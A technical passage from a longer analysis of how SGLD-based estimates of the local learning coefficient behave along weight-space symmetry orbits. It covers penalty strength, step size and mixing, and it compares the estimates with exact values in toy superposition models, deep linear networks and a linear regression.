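A symmetry that comes from the architecture preserves the loss on every example, so every batch gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. Only the penalty and the added noise move the weights along the orbit.

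### What each direction contributes

Suppose that, near w*, the loss is Lₙ(w*) + ½ Σ hᵢxᵢ², where xᵢ is the displacement along the ith eigenvector of the Hessian and hᵢ is its curvature. The sampling density is then a product of Gaussians, and xᵢ has variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average loss in that direction is half of hᵢ times this variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to λ̂:

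½ · nβhᵢ / (nβhᵢ + γ).

If nβhᵢ is much larger than γ, direction i contributes about 1/2 to the estimate. An orbit direction has hᵢ = 0, so it contributes exactly zero for any γ.

In the table, nβ = 10,000, which corresponds to about 117,000 training examples. Two of the three directions have positive curvature, so the true coefficient is 1.

| Direction | h | nβh | γ = 0.01 | γ = 1 | γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
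| Stiff | 1 | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.495 |
| Weak | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.495 | 0.250 | 0.005 |
| Flat (orbit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum, λ̂ | | | 0.995 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

At γ = 100, the weak direction is almost indistinguishable from an orbit direction, and λ̂ is half the true value. More data would correct this because nβ grows with n. At γ = 1, the weak direction would contribute 0.45 with about 1.3 million examples.

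The sum is half of MacKay's effective dimension with the scale δ set to γ/(nβ). Choosing γ therefore sets a gradual eigenvalue cutoff, although the estimator doesn't require computing the eigenvalues.

If γ is larger than nβhᵢ in every direction, the sum reduces to about nβ/(2γ) times the trace of the Hessian, so the estimate is inversely proportional to γ. It also loses its invariance under rescaling, because the trace changes along the orbit. Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ can overwhelm the gradient of the loss and make the estimate insensitive to the local geometry. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), estimates for a single trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only γ and the step size changed. The paper recommends keeping both fixed when comparing models, which makes comparisons fairer, but two models with different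 numbers of weak directions can still have different errors.

Real orbits are usually curved, so the directions don't separate exactly. But a fixed penalty acts like a Gaussian prior, so the estimate still tends to λ(κ) for large nβ, as long as the samples stay where the orbit coordinates (t, x) are valid.

The estimator can handle directions in which the loss is not quadratic, which is its main advantage over counting Hessian eigenvalues. With nβ = 10,000, a direction with loss x⁴ contributes 0.249 at γ = 1, close to the correct 1/4, but 0.18 at γ = 100.

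Crossings converge much more slowly. For x²y² with the penalty centred on the crossing, Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives an exact formula for the average loss. For small γ²/(nβ), it gives

λ̂ ≈ 1/2 − 1/(log(16nβ/γ²) − 0.58).

With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, this is 0.41. The logarithm comes from the multiplicity m = 2, and the error would remain even with a perfect sampler.

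### Step size

A finite step size changes the distribution that the chain samples. Let a = nβh + γ be the total curvature of the sampling exponent in one direction. With exact gradients, the update in that direction is

x ← (1 − ηa/2) x + √η ξ.

In the long run the variance V is the same before and after a step, so V = (1 − ηa/2)² V + η. Solving for V gives

V = 1 / (a(1 − ηa/4)).

The correct variance is 1/a, so the step size inflates the direction's contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηa/4). If ηa is 4 or more, each step overshoots by at least the previous displacement, and the chain does not converge. In a flat direction the variance is also slightly too large, but the contribution is zero because the loss does not depend on x.

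The next table uses the three directions above with γ = 1. The last two columns give 2/(ηa), roughly the number of steps before the chain's position in a given direction no longer depends much on its starting point.

| η | Stiff | Weak | Flat | Steps to forget, weak | Steps to forget, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.513 | 0.250 | 0 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
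| 10⁻⁴ | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.000 | 0.250 | 0 | 3,300 | 6,700 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁴ | diverges | – | – | – | – |

At η = 3 × 10⁻⁴, the chain is stable, but the stiff direction contributes as much to the estimate as four directions should. An estimate can therefore be badly wrong well before the chain visibly diverges.

Lau and colleagues detect such errors with the acceptance test from Metropolis-adjusted Langevin sampling, which rejects some proposed steps to correct for discretisation. They compute the acceptance probability but don't reject any steps, and they recommend a step size that gives an average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the step size should be smaller, although their appendix reverses this adjustment by mistake.

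Random batches add another error in the stiff directions. At a solution that reproduces the data distribution, the gradient on a single example has variance h in a direction of curvature h. In the example above, with h = 1, η = 10⁻⁵ and batches of 500, batch noise adds half as much variance at each step as the deliberate noise, which raises the stiff contribution from 0.51 to about 0.77. Random batches add no such error along the orbit of an architectural symmetry, because the batch gradient has no component there.

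Lau and colleagues found that SGLD agreed with a full-batch sampler on a small ReLU network. However, they generated the labels without noise, so the gradient on every example was zero at w*, and the test largely excluded error from minibatch gradient noise.

### Slow movement along an orbit

Along a flat direction, only the penalty pulls the weights back. Each step shrinks a displacement by a factor of 1 − ηγ/2, so the chain's starting position on the orbit affects its later positions for about 2/(ηγ) steps. When the step size is small, this is often far longer than the whole run.

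Incomplete mixing along an orbit does not bias λ̂. The learning coefficient and the leading-order average of nβκ are the same at every point of the orbit, so a chain gives the right average even if it covers only a short piece.

Unlike an orbit direction, a weak direction needs a long chain to contribute fully, because the chain starts at w*, where the loss is lowest. With η = 10⁻⁵ and γ = 1, the weak direction in the table contributes only about 0.045 after 10,000 steps, compared with 0.25 in the long run. Lau and colleagues recommend lengthening the chain until the recorded loss levels off, since even a slow rise can indicate a significant underestimate. Movement along an orbit doesn't change the loss, so it affects neither this check nor the estimate.

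Very small steps make the problem worse. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* notes that the chain can freeze, which gives an estimate near zero. Samples from a frozen chain can't be used to tell a stiff direction from one along an orbit.

With the settings Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks, a chain covers little of an orbit. For networks with about a thousand weights, they took 10,000 steps with η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and γ = 1. It would take about four million steps for a chain's position on the orbit to stop depending on where it started. The noise moved the weights by only about √(10,000η) = 0.07 in each flat direction, so the chain stayed local because it was short, and the penalty hardly mattered.

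A chain of T steps started at w* affects weak directions roughly as much as a penalty of strength 1/(ηT), which is 200 here. Lowering γ below 200 without lengthening the chain changes little.

There is some theory on mixing for compact orbits. *Poincare Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Łojasiewicz Measures* (2025) studies continuous-time Langevin dynamics with exact gradients, for a class of losses whose minimisers form a compact smooth manifold. When the manifold is more than a single point, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of its Laplacian bounds the mixing constant. This eigenvalue does not depend on the temperature, so the convergence time grows only in proportion to the inverse temperature, up to logarithmic factors, instead of exponentially.

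In the units of the SGLD update, where the noise does not shrink with temperature, the time to travel around an orbit therefore does not grow with nβ. For a circle of radius 1, the eigenvalue is 1, and with η = 10⁻⁵ and no penalty, the chain's angle decorrelates from its starting value over about 200,000 steps. The theorem does not cover the hyperbola, which is unbounded, or rank-deficient products, whose solution sets cross themselves.

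### Steep and singular places on an orbit

Rotations preserve the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a step size that works at one point of their orbit works at every point. Under a rescaling symmetry the eigenvalues can change along the orbit, so a step size that works at one point can fail at another. On the hyperbola ab = 1, for example, the curvature across the orbit is 2(a² + b²), which grows without limit.

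With nβ = 10,000, η = 10⁻⁵ and a very small γ, the transverse direction contributes 0.56 to λ̂ at (1, 1), 0.92 at (3, 1/3) and 2.5 at (4, 1/4). The chain is unstable beyond about a = 4.5. Drifting along an unbounded orbit therefore biases λ̂ upwards, even though the true coefficient is the same everywhere on the orbit.

This drift is less likely because the strip of near-solutions is widest around (1, 1), so random motion tends to carry the chain back there, and because reaching a = 4.5 from (1, 1) takes on the order of a million steps at this step size. The risk of instability is greater if training ends at a steep point. At (10, 1/10) the chain is unstable from the start unless η is below 2 × 10⁻⁶, and such small steps make it move even more slowly along the weak directions.

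Preconditioning addresses this by giving each weight its own step size. Lau and colleagues used a fixed diagonal matrix to undo a known rescaling of a ReLU network, because the original sampler would have required prohibitively small steps. The variance of the noise added to each weight must scale with that weight's step size, or the chain samples the wrong distribution, but the update they print scales only the gradient term.

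In practice, the right matrix has to be learned during sampling. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) learns a diagonal matrix, using a version of SGLD that adapts the step size of each weight. But at (1, 1) in the two-weight model, both weights have the same curvature, so a diagonal matrix cannot speed up the flat direction (1, −1) without also speeding up the stiff direction (1, 1).

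Preconditioning can also make instability easier to notice. *From Global to Local* reports that, for an attention head in a four-layer transformer, a preconditioned chain returns NaNs when the step size is too large. Plain SGLD can instead return a plausible but inaccurate estimate.

An orbit can also lead towards a fixed point with a smaller coefficient. For the neuron with loss a²b⁴, the solution w* = (0, 0.3) has λ = 1/2, and its orbit is the half-axis b > 0. The orbit never reaches the origin, where λ = 1/4, but the chain can. As b shrinks, the loss constrains a more weakly, so there are more near-solutions around the origin and the chain tends to stay there. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, a long run gives an estimate of about 1/4, which is the coefficient at the origin rather than at w*. At η = 10⁻⁵, random motion covers the distance of 0.3 in roughly 9,000 steps. A larger γ or a shorter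 chain would keep the chain from reaching the origin, but would also hide weak directions.

General convergence theory gives little assurance that SGLD converges on deep linear networks. According to *From Global to Local*, most guarantees for SGLD over the whole weight space assume that the gradient changes at a bounded rate or satisfies some other growth condition. With full gradients, the discretised dynamics diverge if the gradient grows faster than linearly. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient grows faster than linearly whenever there are at least two layers, the smallest example being the loss (ab − 1)².

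These results concern the whole weight space, and a short chain near w* may never reach the steep regions. Even so, no theorem yet explains why local estimates work as well as they do. According to *From Global to Local*, a central open question is what determines the region that a chain effectively explores.

### Negative estimates

The true λ is never negative, but λ̂ is negative if the sampled losses average less than the loss at w*. This can happen when training stops before reaching a minimum. If the chain descends to a minimum with lower loss than w*, λ̂ falls by nβ times the difference. With nβ = 10,000, a difference of 0.001 lowers λ̂ by 10.

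A slope without curvature has a similar effect. For a linear loss with gradient g, Cai shows that the estimate is −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. A gradient of length 10⁻⁴ therefore gives −1 when nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1. In Cai's image classifiers, λ̂ averaged about −3,161 after one epoch of training.

The loss has no slope along an exact orbit direction, so such a direction cannot cause this error. An approximate symmetry can cause it, because the loss may slope gently along a direction that looks flat. A chain can then follow the slope a long way before the penalty stops it.

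Shorter chains, smaller steps and a larger γ all make negative estimates less likely, but each can also hide weak directions and make the estimate too low. For chains that fall to a lower loss or blow up, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and gradually reducing the step size while lengthening the chain. A positive estimate can also be too low because the chain fell to a lower loss. If the stiff directions contribute 50 and the descent subtracts 10, the estimate is 40, which looks reasonable.

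### Estimators that do not need a baseline

The trouble with negative estimates comes from subtracting Lₙ(w*). Toru Imai proposed an alternative in 2019 that uses the variance of the sampled loss instead of its average:

λ̂_var = (nβ)² Var(Lₙ(w)).

Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so no baseline is necessary. The formula comes from differentiating log Z(t) twice. The second derivative is the variance of K, and since log Z(t) is about −λ log t, that variance is about λ/t².

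For a quadratic loss without a slope, let ρᵢ = nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ). A direction contributes ½ρᵢ to the average-based estimate and ½ρᵢ² to the variance-based one. Orbit directions again contribute zero. With γ = 1, the weak direction in the example contributes 0.25 to the average-based estimate but only 0.125 to the variance-based one, which is therefore even further below the true value. With exact sampling, the two estimates differ by ½ Σ ρᵢ(1 − ρᵢ), which comes entirely from directions that are neither clearly stiff nor clearly flat. A large difference is a sign that γ is suppressing the contributions of weak directions. Step-size errors can obscure this difference, because a finite step inflates the variance-based contribution by the square of the earlier factor.

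Evaluating the loss on batches causes a larger problem. Batch noise averages out of the mean, but it adds to the variance, which the estimator multiplies by (nβ)². In a test by Cai with nβ = 10,000, noise with standard deviation 0.002 added 6.25 to an estimate that should have been about 0.5, even after averaging 64 evaluations at each weight setting.

Cai corrects this by evaluating the loss on several independent batches at every retained weight setting, then subtracting the batch noise, measured by the spread among these evaluations, from the overall variance. In the same test, the correction lowered the estimate for x² from 6.83 to 0.58, close to the 0.55 expected at that step size. In the image classifiers, batch noise accounted for 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40.

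Cai proves that the corrected variance is unbiased for the path the chain actually took, provided that the evaluation batches are not used to move the chain. The correction does not fix errors caused by too large a step size or by failing to explore the weak directions. A slope also still affects the estimate after the baseline is removed. For a linear loss, the variance-based estimate is +(nβ)²|g|²/γ, the same size as before but with the opposite sign.

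Sampling at several temperatures also avoids the baseline. The average of nLₙ(w) is approximately a constant plus λ/β, so λ is the slope of a plot of this average against 1/β. Watanabe proposed a version with two temperatures, and Wei, Murfet and colleagues fitted a straight line through several in the 2022 version of *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*. Ferry and colleagues point out that the plot need not be straight for finite n, especially for deep models, so the estimate depends on the choice of temperatures. Their 2026 estimator fits a local quadratic in 1/β to allow for this curvature.

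The quadratic example shows one way such a bend can arise. A stiff direction gives a nearly straight line with slope 1/2, and an orbit direction contributes nothing at any temperature. A weak direction starts with slope 1/2 at low temperature and levels off as the temperature rises and the penalty comes to dominate the loss. Its slope at any β is ½ρᵢ², the same as its contribution to the variance-based estimate. Fitting the bend therefore gives a more accurate slope at β = 1/log n, but with γ = 1 the weak direction still contributes only 0.125 there. Recovering the rest of the 1/2 requires either more data or a smaller γ with a chain long enough to benefit from it.

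## Tests on models whose coefficient is known

When we can calculate the learning coefficient λ exactly, we can check sampling estimates against it. In a small autoencoder with one orbit direction, the estimates are too high by 0.5 to 1.4, which makes them too inaccurate to detect an effect of 0.5. Deep linear networks have thousands of orbit directions, and their estimates are accurate enough to show that these directions contribute very little. However, the published tests rarely use solutions where the symmetry acts freely. The cleanest measurement of one half per dimension comes from linear regression, where the evidence has an exact formula and no sampling is needed.

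### Polygons in a toy model of superposition

The toy model of superposition is a small autoencoder that Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has hidden dimensions. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated λ for several of its solutions and compared the results with SGLD estimates. The network computes

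f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where W has one column and b has one bias for each feature. With two hidden dimensions and six features, there are 12 + 6 = 18 weights. Each input has a single nonzero feature, picked at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference between input and output.

Rotating all the columns of W by the same angle leaves WᵀW unchanged, so the orbits have dimension 1. At several local minima, the columns point to the corners of a regular polygon. The table describes three of these minima. Their losses differ, so for each one, K is the loss minus its value at that minimum.

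| Solution | Sixth feature | Loss | λ | SGLD estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | column near zero, negative bias | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 ± 0.85 |
| 5⁺-gon | column zero, bias 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 ± 1.27 |
| 6-gon | sixth corner of a hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 ± 0.59 |

At the 5⁺-gon, 17 of the 18 Hessian eigenvalues are positive. The rotation symmetry makes the remaining one zero, so the quotient by rotation is regular and λ = (18 − 1)/2 = 17/2. The same count applies to the 6-gon.

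At the 5-gon, a negative bias keeps the sixth output at zero, and the sixth column is too short to activate the other outputs. Small changes to the column's two entries and to that bias therefore have no effect. These three extra flat directions lower λ to (18 − 1 − 3)/2 = 7. For p from 5 to 8, a polygon with p corners has λ = (3p − 1)/2 however many unrepresented features there are, because small changes to those features' columns and biases have no effect.

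For the estimates, Chen and colleagues used 5,000 data points, γ = 0.1 and ten chains of 10,000 steps at each solution. They discarded a chain if more than 5% of its samples had lower loss than the starting solution, and they adjusted the step size until most chains passed. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the remaining chains.

All three estimates are too high, by about 0.7, 1.4 and 0.5, while the rotation changes λ by only 0.5. If the rotation direction were constrained, the exact values would be 7.5, 9 and 9, which are all closer to the estimates. This is not evidence against the rule, because the Hessian calculation does not depend on sampling. But we could not have inferred from the estimates alone that the rotation direction is free.

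The excess is probably systematic, because averaging ten chains would reduce the random error to between 0.2 and 0.4. Step size can't explain much of it, since the positive bias at the 5⁺-gon has curvature 2 and its contribution is only about 1.5% too large at the step size of 5 × 10⁻⁵. Discarding the chains that reached lower losses does push the average up.

The sample size matters too. With 5,000 data points, nβ is only 587, and the sampled entries of the sixth column at the 5⁺-gon typically vary by about 0.1. That is enough to switch the sixth output off for some inputs, whereas the exact calculation assumes it stays on. At the 5-gon, the sixth column is certain not to affect the other outputs only while its length is below about 0.24. Noise alone would move each of its entries by about 0.7 over the run, so the chain reaches places where these weights affect the loss.

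Chen and colleagues also sampled around a solution where all outputs are zero for every input. Small changes to any of the 18 weights leave the loss unchanged, so λ = 0. The estimate was 0.000. This agrees with the prediction that flat directions contribute nothing, but it's an easy test because any chain that stays in the flat region gives an estimate of exactly zero.

The rule doesn't apply to the 4-gons, because the loss there has no well-defined Hessian: its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. With four features, Chen and colleagues obtain 4, 4.5, 5 or 5.5, depending on the region of approach. Only 5.5 equals (12 − 1)/2.

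A second experiment tested λ through the Bayesian posterior. The 6-gon has lower loss than the 5-gon but a larger λ, so the posterior should favour the 5-gon for small samples and the 6-gon for large ones. Setting the two approximate free energies equal gives

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75,

where 2.75 is an estimate of the prior's contribution. The solution is n ≈ 601. In posterior samples drawn with a different method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the change occurred between 600 and 700.

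This agreement supports the difference of 1.5 between the two coefficients. It cannot test the effect of the rotation, which lowers both coefficients by 0.5 and so cancels in the difference. The agreement also depends on the sampler having used the full squared error, as the prediction does. The likelihood that Chen and colleagues give has half the squared error in its exponent, which would put the predicted change near n = 1,300.

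### Deep linear networks

In a deep linear network, the symmetry can account for most of the weights. A network with ten layers of width 100 has 100,000 weights, and the symmetry of its nine hidden spaces has dimension 90,000. For a target of full rank, the exact coefficient is 5,000, compared with d/2 = 50,000. If sampling failed to treat the orbit directions as free, the estimate could be ten times too high.

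Lau and colleagues compared SGLD estimates with exact coefficients for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. They started some chains at weights that reproduce the target exactly and others at minima found by gradient descent. The estimates followed the theoretical values closely in both cases, as they had in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. In the second case, which is closer to practice, using the same data for training and estimation did not appear to harm the estimates.

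The main comparison is a plot, which is mostly useful for seeing agreement across several orders of magnitude. It groups the networks by number of weights and does not separate full-rank targets from rank-deficient ones.

According to *From Global to Local*, Lau and colleagues generated solutions at random but compared each estimate with the smallest coefficient among all solutions for that target. That minimum is only a lower bound on the coefficient at the sampled solution. If all layers have the same width and the target has full rank, every weight matrix must be invertible and all solutions have the same coefficient, so the bound is exact. If the target is rank-deficient, the coefficient at the sampled solution can be larger, so an estimate that matches the bound may be too low.

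The rescaling test by Lau and colleagues, described earlier, used ReLU networks, not linear ones. Its constant estimates are weaker evidence than they seem. If we multiply some weights by c and their step size by c², and scale the noise to match, the chain follows the same path as before in rescaled coordinates, apart from the effect of the penalty. A preconditioner that exactly undoes the rescaling therefore makes nearly constant estimates almost inevitable. Constant estimates also don't show that the value is correct, since the test would miss an error of the same size at every point.

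### The 2025 sampler benchmark

*From Global to Local* improves on the earlier test by using solutions whose local coefficient is known exactly. The benchmark covers five samplers, including plain SGLD and two versions that adapt each weight's step size. Every network has layers of equal width. The largest class has 2 to 40 layers and widths from 500 to 3,000. Each run uses a million data points, γ = 1 and 50,000 steps, and averages the loss over the last tenth of the chain.

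The benchmark has two kinds of solution:

- **Special solutions** have the smallest coefficient available for the target. The target's rank r is at most half the width w, and every matrix in the network also has rank r.
- **Generic solutions** have matrices with independently chosen ranks. The exact calculation becomes slow for large networks, so these have at most about 10,000 weights.

This division differs from the one between full-rank and rank-deficient targets, which the results do not separate. With L layers, the stabiliser of a special solution has dimension (L − 1)(w − r)². Since r is at most w/2, the hidden symmetry never acts freely at these solutions.

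The action is free at only a few generic solutions. With equal widths, it is locally free exactly when at most one matrix is singular. If two are singular, some transformations of the spaces between them leave every matrix unchanged. Under the benchmark's recipe, only about 3% of generic networks meet this condition. The benchmark is therefore a good test of sampling near singular solutions, but it contains few cases where the formula (d − k)/2 applies.

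The special solutions of a deep linear network have large orbits. For ten layers of width 100 and a target of rank 50, the orbit has dimension 67,500. The exact coefficient is 4,437.5, while half the difference between the number of weights and the orbit dimension is 16,250. If each orbit direction wrongly added 0.01 to the estimate, the total would be 675 too high, an error of about 15%.

Every sampler in the benchmark had an average relative error close to zero at some step size, so orbit directions must have contributed far less than 1/2 each, unless underestimates in other directions cancelled a large error. However, many plain SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes that gave accurate averages. The two adaptive samplers were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less. They also ranked networks by λ more reliably, although this advantage was less clear in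 the smallest class of special solutions.

In the direct comparison of the two kinds of solution, which used small networks, SGLD was accurate at generic solutions but consistently too low at special ones. Larger steps mostly caused numerical failures. Multiplicity explains only a small part of a shortfall in wide networks, because it lowers the estimate by roughly (m − 1)/log(nβ), which is at most about half a unit for five layers. A more likely cause is that the chains had not explored the directions in which the loss grows slowly. The adaptive samplers gave values that were too high at generic solutions, and the benchmark does not explain why.

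This comparison uses the step size that gave the most accurate average for each sampler. Choosing it requires knowing λ, so the results show what a well-tuned sampler can achieve, not the error to expect on a network whose coefficient is unknown.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about how estimates vary along an orbit, because no network appears at two points of the same orbit with everything else held fixed. Each network receives a single random change of basis, which moves it to another point with the same coefficient. These changes are mild, with stretching factors between 0.61 and 1.65, to avoid numerical problems. In the two-weight model, moving from (1, 1) to (1.65, 0.61) raises the curvature across the orbit only from 4 to 6.2.

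### Measuring the log n slope directly

Rao avoids sampling altogether by studying a regression whose evidence has an exact formula. The model is

y = xᵀBθ + noise,

with d weights in θ, a fixed matrix B of rank r, and a Gaussian prior on θ. Adding any vector v with Bv = 0 to θ leaves the predictions unchanged. These translations form a group of dimension k = d − r that acts freely everywhere, and the quotient is regular. The rule therefore gives λ = (d − k)/2 = r/2.

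The exact log evidence contains the term

−½ Σ log(1 + αnsᵢ),

where α is the prior variance divided by the noise variance, and the sᵢ are the eigenvalues of BᵀX̂B, with X̂ the average of xxᵀ over the data. A nonzero eigenvalue contributes about −½ log n for large n. A zero eigenvalue contributes log 1 = 0 at every sample size, so orbit directions add nothing even when n is small.

Rao computed this evidence for d = 6 and a range of sample sizes starting at 50. To isolate the complexity penalty, we can subtract the log evidence from the maximum log-likelihood and measure how fast the difference grows with log n. The last column of the table gives this slope, calculated from the errors Rao reports.

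| Rank r | Symmetry dimension | Predicted λ | Measured slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3 | 3.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |

Each added dimension of symmetry lowers the slope by about 0.51 on average, and no slope differs from the prediction by more than 0.07. This test has much finer resolution than the toy model, but it is also much easier, because the orbits are straight, the loss is exactly quadratic, and it doesn't rely on a sampler that could fail.

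Two formulas in Rao's paper need correction. The proposition about BIC gives the wrong sign for BIC's error, although the measured errors have the right sign. BIC underestimates the log evidence by ((d − r)/2) log n. The proposed estimator of λ has an extra factor of one half and doesn't subtract the log-likelihood, which grows in proportion to n and so dominates the estimate.

The earlier dictionary comparison uses a minimal set of three vectors and a redundant set of six. Their exact log evidences are −297.53 and −297.76, while BIC gives −293.80 and −301.75. This is weaker support for the rule because, in the model as Rao states it, each data point has its own coefficients and the dictionary is fixed. Integrating out the coefficients therefore leaves no weights to learn and no log n penalty. The evidence also depends on the lengths of the dictionary vectors, so two dictionaries with the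 same span can have log evidences that differ in proportion to n, contrary to the paper's general claim.

### What a decisive test would vary

A decisive test of the sampling estimator would change the orbit dimension while keeping the function, the data and the exact coefficient the same. Deep linear networks allow this. Suppose the target is the 10 × 10 identity matrix and every layer starts as the identity. As noted earlier, λ is then 50 at any depth, while the orbit dimension grows with each added layer. A single layer is ordinary linear regression and is the control.

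The table also includes targets of rank 5, with every layer equal to the target. The last column gives λ after adding a squared penalty for each orbit direction, as in the earlier comparison.

| Layers | Target rank | Weights d | Orbit dimension k | (d − k)/2 | λ | λ with orbit directions pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
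| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 75 | 62.5 | 47 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 675 | 162.5 | 45 | 382.5 |

The full-rank rows have no weak directions to confuse with orbit directions. If the inputs are uncorrelated and both the inputs and the noise have unit variance, a network with L identity layers has exactly 100 Hessian eigenvalues equal to L, and the rest are zero. Dividing the step size by L keeps the step-size error nearly the same at every depth. Using the same dataset throughout would also cancel much of the random error from the data.

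Any remaining rise in the estimate with depth would then be the amount that the orbit directions wrongly contribute. At ten layers, a contribution of 0.01 from each direction would raise the estimate by 9. Pinning those directions should raise it by 450, which tests whether the sampler can detect them when they affect the loss.

A separate comparison would keep the depth fixed and move along the orbit by multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c. The coefficient stays at 50, but in a ten-layer network the nonzero curvature rises from 10 to about 17 when c = 3. Running plain SGLD at both points, with step sizes chosen by a rule that doesn't use λ, would show whether the estimate stays constant in practice. A preconditioner designed to undo the known rescaling would invalidate the test by removing this change in curvature.

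The rank-5 rows test the formula's failure when the action is not free. At ten layers, a reasonably accurate estimate would easily distinguish the true value of 45 from the orbit count of 162.5. Ruling out 50, which comes from subtracting the dimension of the whole group, would be harder. The multiplicity here is 26, so with a million data points even a perfect sampler would give an estimate about 2 units below λ.
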